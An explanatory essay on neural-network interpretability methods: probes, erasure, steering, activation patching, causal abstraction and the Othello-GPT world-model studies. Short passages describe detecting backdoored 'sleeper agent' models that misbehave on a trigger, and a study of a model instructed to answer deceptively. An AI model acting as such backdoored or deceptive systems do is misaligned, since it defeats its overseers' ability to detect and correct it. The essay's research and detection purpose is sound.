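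No single control is enough, since a selective probe can still follow an accidental correlation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers report control tasks, use the simplest probe that works, show results for all layers instead of only the best one, and check that findings hold across repeated runs and different data splits. It also recommends testing separately whether the network uses the information, which none of these controls can show.

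### A perfect probe of a value that does nothing

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove this last point with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes three digits, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. In between, it computes three hidden values:

first = i + j

second = i + j + k

third = k

output = 0 × first + 1 × second + 0 × third

For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A researcher might guess that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third, as a person would. A probe on the first hidden value seems to confirm this. It recovers i + j without error and needs no learned weights, because the value already is i + j. A probe on the third value recovers k just as easily.

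But changing the first value from 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9, because that value has a weight of zero in the output. The network gets its answer from the second value, which combines all three digits in one step, and never adds the first value to the third.

Observation alone would make the wrong account look even more plausible. If the digits are independent and equally likely, the first hidden value correlates with the output at about 0.82, because both depend on i and j, just as the thermometer and the warm radiator both depended on the clock. Changing the input doesn't expose the mistake either. If i goes from 2 to 3, the first value rises from 5 to 6 and the output from 9 to 10, as the researcher would expect. Only changing the hidden value while keeping the inputs fixed shows that it has no effect on the output.

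This probe is already perfect and too simple to have memorised anything, so a better one wouldn't help. But Geiger and colleagues built the network to make a logical point, and it isn't evidence of how often training produces such unused values.

### The same argument about brains

Neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain activity before anyone trained them on networks, and they have had a very similar dispute. In a typical experiment, people look at striped patterns in a scanner that records activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. If a classifier can tell from the voxels which way the stripes were tilted, researchers often conclude that the brain area represents tilt. Vilarroya had already listed this step among the field's unproven assumptions in *The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms* (2013). Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*,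 call it the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. (This is a different Ritchie from the one who worked on the sunburst maze.)

The usual defence of the dictum is that a linear classifier resembles a nerve cell adding up its inputs, so the brain can read anything the classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning they use any difference between the conditions, including differences the brain ignores. Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, where tilt is easy to decode. Cells in V1 do respond to tilt, but they are arranged in columns about as narrow as a voxel or narrower, so it is unclear how a scanner could detect them. The classifier may instead be using uneven sampling of the columns, the way V1 maps the visual field, or the edges of the pattern. Decoding may therefore be poor evidence for a conclusion even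 when the conclusion is correct.

Higher accuracy isn't a reliable guide either. One study decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from the motion area MT. Yet most cells in MT respond to direction, compared with fewer than half in V1, and silencing MT damages a monkey's judgement of moving dots. A failed probe is just as hard to interpret. In another study, scanner data from one part of a monkey's brain did not reveal which face the monkey was looking at, although single cells there carried strong information about it.

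Ritchie and colleagues think a link with behaviour can help show whether the brain uses decoded information. In one experiment, the category of a shape was decodable both from early visual areas and from a later area, the lateral occipital cortex. In the later area, it was decodable when people answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. The early areas didn't show this difference, which suggests people's answers depended on the later area. But information can predict behaviour merely because it correlates with whatever the brain uses, so Ritchie and colleagues also ask for a model of how people reach their answers from the activity. For example, cases close to a classifier's dividing line should be hard for people too, and experiments have found that people respond more slowly to them.

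The dictum is still in use. *Canonical template tracking*, a later paper on brain-imaging methods, states that decoding above chance reveals the content of brain representations.

Researchers who study artificial networks don't have to worry about voxels, but their probes are just as prone to exploit any information that predicts the target, and the first value in Geiger's network would satisfy the dictum perfectly. Their main advantage is that they can easily intervene on the network.

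### What a probe is good for

A successful probe, with suitable controls, shows that a layer still has the information. Sometimes that is all a researcher needs to know, for instance when checking whether a network still holds sensitive personal details. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the information is absent. *Excess Separability* notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that point in the network. The property could be there in another form or at another layer.

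Researchers can also use probes to choose where to intervene. The weights w of a linear probe define a direction in the activations, and moving the activations along it changes the probe's answer from "black" to "white". If the network uses the same direction, its output should change to match. Barez and colleagues think probing is most productive as a source of such hypotheses. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that simpler probes may be more likely to find the directions that matter, but say nobody had shown this systematically.

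Finally, a probe can be a useful detector whether or not the network uses what the probe detects. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. The researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" or "no", and subtracted the average activations for "no" from those for "yes". The resulting direction separated triggered from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the examples used to find it contained neither the trigger nor any harmful behaviour.

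The detector worked partly because the two kinds of input produced very different activations, so many directions would have separated them. Its success is therefore weak evidence that this direction stands for danger, and gives little assurance about models that nobody trained to have a trigger. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes for unsafe requests flagged about a third of the OR-Bench requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless. The probes used the default threshold. Raising it would reduce these false alarms, but the probes would miss more unsafe requests.

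## How can one test whether a network uses what a probe finds?

Researchers test whether a network uses what a probe reads from its activations by editing those activations. They can erase the property the probe found, push it towards another value, or substitute activations the network computed for a different input. Any of these edits can give misleading results, so researchers also have to check the edit itself.

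### Erasing a property

If a network relies on a property, it should do its task worse once the property is gone. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this reasoning to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They start with a linear probe, whose weights w define a direction in the activations h. Subtracting everything that lies along this direction leaves

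h′ = h − ((w · h) ÷ (w · w)) w

The probe in the earlier invented example had weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and the activations were 2 and −1. Both w · h and w · w equal 2.5, so the formula subtracts w once and leaves 0.5 and −1.5. Their weighted sum is zero, as it will be for every other input, so the probe can no longer distinguish "yes" from "no".

A new probe might still find the property along some other direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore train another probe on the edited activations, erase its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label by more than about a percentage point. BERT then predicts words from the edited activations. They compare the damage to its predictions with the damage from erasing the same number of random directions, because any large edit might make the predictions worse.

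Before any erasure, BERT's word predictions were right about 94% of the time. These are the results for its last layer, in per cent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
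| Type of name, such as a person | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task was close to zero, though six properties are too few to estimate it well. Phrase boundaries give stronger evidence that a probe can find a property the task does not depend on. A probe for phrase starts was 85% accurate, compared with 59% for always guessing the same answer, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after this information was erased. The boundaries therefore look like an inert representation at this layer and for this task.

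BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but not in its last. Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict and erased information about phrase boundaries from earlier layers. Predictions worsened most when they erased it around layers 5 to 7, in the middle of the network, though the effect was small for the start of a phrase.

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it looks. BERT's activations at each word have 768 dimensions, so erasing 738 leaves only 30, and erasing as many at random did nearly as much damage. The evidence is stronger for the 12 parts of speech. When Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the erased tag back as an extra input and retrained its output stage, accuracy rose to 97%. This suggests that the loss came mainly from the missing part of speech, although retraining with the extra input also raises accuracy by 3 or 4 points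 when nothing has been erased.

BERT's mistakes after the erasure were also the kind one would expect from a network that lacks information about which part of speech to produce. For example, it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". At 12,700 places where the right answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards.

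### Adding a direction

Steering pushes the activations towards a chosen value instead of leaving the network without one:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction and α sets the strength of the push. Researchers can take v from a probe's weights, or from the difference between the average activations on two sets of inputs, as with the detector for sleeper agents. In the invented example, taking v = w and α = −1.2 changes the activations to 0.2 and −1.6, which lowers the probe's score from 1.5 to −1.5 and its probability of "yes" from 0.82 to 0.18. Adding a multiple of the probe's own weights always changes its score, so the test is whether the network's output changes to match.

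Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* with sentences such as "The boy with the keys [blank] the door". BERT should rank "locks" above "lock" because "boy" is singular. One of their methods, AlterRep, finds a series of directions as in amnesic probing, but pushes the activations across to the "plural" side of each probe's dividing line. In the last layer, this cut BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero at most of the intervention strengths tested. General damage would have left BERT choosing between the two verb forms at random and right about half the time. BERT was wrong nearly every time, so it must have been responding to the new value.

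But at the last layer, it is hard to establish what the state stands for, because BERT only has to choose the word from there. The verb is singular whenever the subject is, so the output would change in the same way whether the direction stood for "the subject is singular" or "write a singular verb".

Researchers also use steering to control models, for example to make a language model more truthful. Control requires only that steering changes the output as intended. To show causal use, researchers also need evidence that the network's activations vary along the steering direction in ordinary runs and that its output depends on this variation.

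### Swapping in activations from another input

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, researchers take the new activations from the network itself. They run it on a source input and save the activations at some place L. They then run it on a base input, put the saved activations at L, and let the rest of the calculation proceed:

result = N(base, with L ← L(source))

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in" with part of its activations replaced by the corresponding part from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model then outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

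Numbers show how specific the prediction can be. Suppose a network adds three digits, and a researcher thinks that it computes i + j at L and then adds k. On 2, 3, 4, L should hold 5 and the output is 9. On 5, 1, 0, L should hold 6. If the researcher runs the network on 2, 3, 4 but puts in the 6, the output should be 6 + 4 = 10. Other networks that also give 9 on 2, 3, 4 would respond differently:

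| What L holds | L on 2, 3, 4 | L on 5, 1, 0 | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| i + j, to which the network adds k | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| j + k, to which the network adds i | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| i + j + k, which the network outputs | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| i + j, which the network never uses | 5 | 6 | 9 |

The last row is the network that doesn't use the value, even though a probe could read it perfectly. The swap immediately shows that the value is unused, and it also distinguishes the two networks that use L for some other sum. Erasing L would have changed the output of all three networks that use it, but would have shown less clearly which sum L held.

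### From one swap to causal abstraction

A single swap can succeed by luck. If the source is 5, 1, 4, which has the same last digit as the base, the network in the third row also gives 10. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. If A is the proposed algorithm and S is its intermediate sum, the requirement is

A(base, with S ← S(source)) = N(base, with L ← L(source))

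In the example, the left side is the source's i and j plus the base's k. The researcher must also find where the network stores k and show that swaps there have the effects the algorithm predicts. If all these predictions hold, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but still gives the right output, both for ordinary inputs and when someone changes the intermediate values.

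Researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts ÷ swaps tested

Some of these will be right even if the network doesn't use the value. Three digits from 0 to 9 make 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. In 6.7% of the pairs, i + j is the same for both inputs, so the algorithm predicts no change, and a network that doesn't use L will match the prediction. With a yes-or-no property and random pairs, the output could match the prediction half the time even if the network doesn't use the state. A score of 50% can therefore be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on the pairs, so testing pairs for which the algorithm predicts a different output is safer.

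Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that perfect scores are uncommon in practice. They mention scores of around 85% in a study of how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task. Such a score is a good reason to use the algorithm as a stand-in for the network, but some of the network's behaviour still differs from the algorithm's.

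Even a perfect score covers only values that the network produces by itself. No two digits add up to 25, so no swap can show what the network would do if L held 25. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) therefore treats agreement under swaps as a weaker relation than agreement under arbitrary changes. The weaker relation is often enough to explain what a network normally does.

In trained networks, a property rarely has a set of activations to itself. It may lie along a direction that runs through many of them, so researchers often swap only what lies along that direction:

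h′ = h(base) + (v · h(source) − v · h(base)) v

Here v has length 1. Distributed alignment search finds v, or a set of several directions, by adjusting them until swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this method to study how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts. Because the search is trained to match the predicted outputs, success on the training pairs is weak evidence, and researchers need to test the directions on new pairs.

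### Did the edit change the right thing?

Suppose a researcher edits BERT's internal representation to change a subject from singular to plural, but BERT still predicts a singular verb. BERT may not use the subject's number, or the edit may have failed to change it. If the verb does change, the edit may have altered something else as well. Canby and colleagues measure both problems with separate probes, trained on sentences not used to design the edit.

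Completeness is how fully the edit sets or removes the target property, and selectivity is how far it leaves other properties alone:

completeness = 1 − distance between the probe's answer and the intended answer

selectivity = 1 − (change in the probe's answer about another property ÷ largest possible change)

The first formula applies to edits that set a value. For an erasure, the intended answer gives every value the same probability, and the formula rescales the distance so that the score still ranges from 0 to 1.

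Here is an invented case. After an edit meant to make "boy" plural, a separate probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. For the other noun, "keys", the probability of "plural" falls from 0.8 to 0.6. It could have fallen by as much as 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. To combine the two, Canby and colleagues use their harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

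reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity ÷ (completeness + selectivity)

This gives 0.82. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is close to zero because its completeness is.

Here are four methods in BERT's last layer, each at its most reliable strength:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
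| FGSM | Sets a value, using a multilayer probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP, as in amnesic probing | Erases the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Setting a value was more reliable than erasing it. Canby and colleagues suggest that the idea of erasing grammatical number is itself the problem, because English nouns have no form that is neither singular nor plural. The low completeness scores could also be partly due to the probes used for checking. These were trained only on activations from ordinary sentences, so their outputs on erased activations may not mean much.

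The most reliable method also varied by layer, with edits based on multilayer probes doing best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful edits may do more collateral damage, which makes it harder to identify what caused a change in the output. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to two other language models, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. A high score means only that, as measured by probes, the edit did what the researcher intended. Selectivity also covers only the properties someone thought to check, which in the BERT experiment was just the number of the other noun.

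Researchers should also show that arbitrary edits of the same size do less. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of thousands of possible "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They then subtracted chosen features:

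h′ = h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)

Each f is how active a feature is, and d is its direction. Some features ranked highly both in a truth probe's weights and in their estimated influence on the model's answer. Removing 16 of these features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only in the probe's weights flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

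Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose the first group partly for its influence on the answer. On statements they had not used to choose the features, editing this group flipped 12% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe's own features. The random control is also weak. Most features are inactive on any one input, and subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing, so the random edits involved the same number of features as the others but were probably smaller. Moving the activations the same distance in a random direction would have been a fairer comparison.

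### Activations the network never produces

An edit can put the network in a state that no input would cause. For example, it can remove grammatical number from the representation of a noun. A very strong push along a steering direction may also produce such a state. The output may then change because the edit disrupted the network's processing, even if the network doesn't normally use the property that the probe found.

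Tiwari and colleagues guard against this by checking that the model still gives a well-formed answer, which it did every time. Removing the shared features shrank the activations by only about 6% on average. In a set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. One would expect this if the removed features had been evidence for "True", whereas random confusion would have been less one-sided.

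Interchange interventions avoid much of the problem because the activations at L come from a real input. The combination can still be unnatural, since everything outside L comes from the base input. Swapping a single direction can more easily create an unnatural combination, because the new state mixes parts of two inputs within the same layer.

### Pathways that are normally dormant

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show how such a mixture can mislead. It takes a number x, computes the hidden values x, 0 and x, and outputs

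0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first value holds x but has no effect on anything. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. The third carries x to the output.

The base input is 1, the source is 5, and the researcher swaps along a direction that runs equally through the first two hidden values. The inputs differ along this direction because their first values differ by 4. The swap splits that difference equally between the two values, so the hidden values change from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as if the direction had carried x. But this route normally adds nothing to the output, because the second value stays at 0 until the swap changes it.

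They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary". Earlier work had found that parts of layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP, a block in layer 8, didn't seem to contribute, but they used distributed alignment search to find a direction there that appeared to carry this information. They found another direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its result.

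The next table shows how much each swap reduces the model's preference for the right name. A fall of 0% means the swap has no effect, 100% means the model is left with no preference between the two names, and more than 100% means it prefers the wrong name on average. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that can't affect the network's later computation.

| What the researchers swapped | Fall in preference for the right name (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
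|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0 |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

If the MLP normally carried the signal, swapping the whole MLP should have transferred it, but doing so made the model slightly surer of the right name. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction, which should have made no difference, also eliminated most of the direction's effect. The residual-stream direction passed this check, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a real representation of the position.

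Wu and colleagues, who include developers of the search method, replied that the check can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the tiny network, the third value carries x. Its direction has a disconnected part too, because raising the third value by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed this part, the swap gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This figure depends on the length of the direction. Removing part of the direction makes it shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues used it at that length, though the formula for a swap assumes a length of 1. At the proper length, the swap gives 5 and the third value passes. But the misleading direction also gives 5 at that length, so the check can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues had called the distinction artificial in such a small example, because one can rotate the hidden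 values so that the two directions exchange roles. The evidence therefore has to come from real models, where such a rotation would mix separate components.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. They reproduced the scores of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and they interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. The model's preference for the right name can fall by a large proportion without changing any answers. For example, if a swap reduces the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about half. Makelov and colleagues think such shifts still matter, because several components may contribute to one answer, and three that each moved the preference by half would together change the answer.

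In another experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that a search can easily find a direction that returns one particular answer, and that this direction would probably fail on any other pair. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others, which is sound advice for any learned edit.

The two groups still disagree about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard these directions as real facts about the geometry of the network, and they are right that such a direction can change the output. But a network causally uses a direction only if its output depends on that direction when nobody is intervening. A pathway that stays inactive on every ordinary input doesn't meet that standard. Swapping the whole component as well as the direction, as in the first row of the table, is a simple way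 to catch many such cases. But a null result for the whole component isn't conclusive, because two real signals inside it could cancel.

### Backup components

An intervention can also miss a real role. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that some components of language models are normally inactive but take over when a researcher disables another component. The same problem arises with the monkeys whose decision-making recovered after researchers silenced the parietal cortex.

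Suppose a main component passes on a signal of 4, and a backup adds whatever is missing:

backup = signal − main, or 0 if that is negative

output = main + backup

Normally the main component gives 4, the backup gives 0 and the output is 4. If a researcher erases the main component, the backup rises to 4 and the output doesn't change, so the main component looks unimportant. If the researcher holds the backup at its usual 0 during the erasure, the output falls to 0. Swapping in a 6 from another input also shows that the main component matters, because the backup stays at 0 and the output becomes 6. But if the researcher swaps in a 1, the backup adds 3 and the output stays at 4. A few swaps in one direction are therefore not enough to tell whether a component matters.

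BERT can repair an edit in a similar way. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, with the word itself unmasked, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The erasure removed what a linear probe could read, but later layers could recover much of it from what was left. So an unchanged output after an early erasure is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property. Researchers can check later layers with a probe and erase the property again wherever it reappears.

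### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

To swap a property, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's values. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, which in effect rotates the activations before the swap. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. The map, φ, could be any reversible function:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h(base)), with some values taken from φ(h(source)))

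Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network fits any algorithm perfectly if φ can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof needs only fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations.

The three digits show roughly how this can happen in a network with random weights that has never learned to add. If every input produces different activations, φ can identify the input 2, 3, 4 from them and put i + j = 5 in one slot and k = 4 in another. A swap changes the first slot to 6, and φ⁻¹ then only has to pick some activations from which the network happens to output 10. The test succeeds, but φ has done the addition. The problem of the overpowered probe therefore remains even when the researcher intervenes.

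This happens in practice too. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary and John task in language models with random weights. They also got perfect fits in the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task.

The proof doesn't hold if only linear maps are allowed, but this restriction assumes that networks store properties linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers had found clearly nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences, but knew of no nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But researchers who mostly search with linear methods wouldn't find many. Canby and colleagues' results in BERT's earlier layers also suggest that linear edits can miss something.

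Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some can link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English verbs don't depend on gender. Plain rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps.

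As with probes, researchers can compare the score with that of an untrained copy of the network. The complexity of the map may also be informative. Sutter and colleagues found that as the Pythia models trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. This suggests that training had made the algorithm's values easier to find, even though researchers could have found them from the start with a complicated enough map. Nobody has settled how much complexity to allow for a given gain in accuracy.

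## Does a network trained on Othello moves use its internal board?

Othello-GPT is a small language model that researchers trained to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the best-known case of a network with a world model, meaning internal states that track the situation behind its inputs. Othello-GPT suits the methods of the last two sections because researchers can calculate the true board after every move and compare it with what they read or change inside the network.

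### Training on moves alone

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. If Black opens at E3, for example, the white disc at E4 lies between E3 and a black disc at E5, so it turns black. A disc can change colour many times during a game, but the list of moves does not include these changes.

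In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in Othello from lists of moves alone. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input indicates that E3 is next to E4 or that there are two players. They generated the 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, so the network learned which moves are legal, but not which are good. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

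Memorising games can't explain how the network predicts legal moves. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal on move sequences it had not seen.

### Reading the board

They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. These are the lowest error rates they found at any layer, in per cent:

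| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

An error rate of 1.7% means about one wrong square per board. The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

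In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) recalls being unimpressed by these results, because a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board from just a record of the moves.

The test on an untrained network gives a partial answer. That network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, but the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong, so evidently a probe of this size can't work out the board from every encoding of the moves. But training might have produced an encoding that the probe could decode more easily, without the network ever computing a board.

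### Editing the board

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They chose a square, decided what it should hold instead, and changed the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported the new board:

h′ = h − α × (slope of the probe's error with respect to h)

Here the error is the mismatch between the probe's answer and the edited board, and α sets the size of each step.

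After Black opens at E3, Black has discs at D4, E3, E4 and E5, and White has one at D5. White can legally play D3, F3 or F5. Suppose a researcher then changes E4 from black to white in the network's record of the board. On the edited board, F3 is illegal because a white disc there would no longer trap anything, while C4, E2 and E6 become legal. If the network uses that record, its five highest-ranked moves should be C4, D3, E2, E6 and F5. No real game reaches this board, because Black's first move always leaves White with one disc.

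In every case, the researchers take as many of the network's top moves as there are legal moves on the edited board, then count the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it takes the place of a legal one. If the network ignored the edit to E4 and filled its list with D3, F3, F5 and two squares that are illegal on both boards, it would score six.

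In 1,000 cases where the edited board could arise in a real game, the network averaged 2.68 errors per case before the edits and 0.12 after. In another 1,000 cases where legal play could never produce the edited board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially informative because those boards can't have come up in training, so the network can't have learned what to do on them that way.

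The edits worked best when they covered several layers. When Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer in one example, a probe on the next layer found the original colour again, much as BERT's later layers recovered parts of speech that researchers had erased. Repeating the edit at later layers stopped this. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer also reduced the errors, but by less, and suggests that several layers build up the representation of the board while others are already using it.

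Li and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time to see which of them affected a given move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because expert players consider more than legality.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same network represents the board linearly after all. They changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. A disc's label therefore changes after each move unless the move flips the disc to the other colour.

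With the old labels, their linear probes were never more than 75% accurate. With the new labels, accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest stage they tested to 99.6% near the end of the network.

The reason is the exclusive choice from an earlier example, which a probe with a hidden layer could compute but a linear probe could not. A disc is black when exactly one of two statements is true: "this disc is mine" and "it is White's turn". So Mitchell was right to suspect that the nonlinear probe did some of the computation itself. But it probably only had to combine whether each disc was "mine" with whose turn it was, rather than work out the board from the moves.

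*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a useful control for both sets of labels. It gives a linear probe a record of who placed a disc on each square, but ignores every later change of colour. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Labels | Probe on the record without colour changes | Probe on the network's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 76.8 | 74.5 |
| Mine, yours, empty | 80.8 | 98.6 |

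Unlike the old linear probes, the new ones found something that required the network to follow the game, because accuracy can't rise from 81% to 99% without keeping track of which discs have changed colour.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network when they choose what to probe for. A person watching the game naturally thinks in terms of black and white. But the network has to predict moves for both players, who follow the same rules, so labeling pieces "mine" and "yours" lets it use the same calculations for both. Nanda and colleagues also imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and stores the square of the distance between them. Whether that counts as a linear representation depends on whether the researcher probes for the distance or its square.

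A strict operationist who defined "represents the board" by a linear probe for black and white would have concluded that Othello-GPT does not represent the board. But researchers who are free to change the labels could keep trying until a probe succeeded by chance. In this case, the new labels had independent support. Some of the network's attention heads, the parts that pass information between positions in the list of moves, take information only from moves by the player to move, and others only from moves by the opponent.

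The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues steered the network by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square at every layer. Flipping a disc this way cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as much as the earlier method did. Erasing a disc cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

Although these edits reached the last layers, they probably did not work simply by raising or lowering the scores of particular moves. The push for a given square and label is the same in every game, so if it acted directly on the output, it would favour much the same moves every time. But the moves it should make legal depend on the surrounding discs. To get the legal moves right in 1,000 different positions, the network has to combine the edited square with its information about the other squares.

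### Which doubts do the edits answer?

Mitchell changed her mind after Nanda's work, and reports that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove its claims. The linear probes are too weak to calculate the board from a list of moves, which removes her original objection that the probe might be doing the calculation instead of the network. The edits answer a different objection, that the network might compute a board but not use it. She accepts that the board is causal and relevant to the task, but doubts it is the kind of abstract, efficient model a person would use.

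Her doubt comes largely from *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 blog post by students in a training programme that Nanda created. They found that the network computes the board using many separate rules, each covering a small area. As Mitchell describes it, one unit in the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Another marks B4 as empty if B4 doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves. Some of these rules are wrong in particular positions, and some contradict each other, but together they almost always give the right board.

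The network is unlikely to replay the game one move at a time, because it has only eight layers, a game can last 60 moves, and it can't feed each board back in to calculate the next. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can read the board even from a one-layer version. One reader of the students' post replied that a bag of rules might be close to the best method for a network with this design. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also records which discs have just changed colour. When they removed this signal for one disc, the network predicted moves as if the disc had not changed, and its errors measured against that unchanged board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

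The edits don't show how the network computes the board, because they change the result and leave the earlier calculation alone. But they are good evidence against the stronger proposal that the network has local rules *instead of* a board. If each possible move had its own rule, with its own record of the squares it needed, changing one record would affect only that move. By contrast, the single edit in the E4 example should make one move illegal and three others legal. The low error rates suggest that the rules for different moves use the same record of each square.

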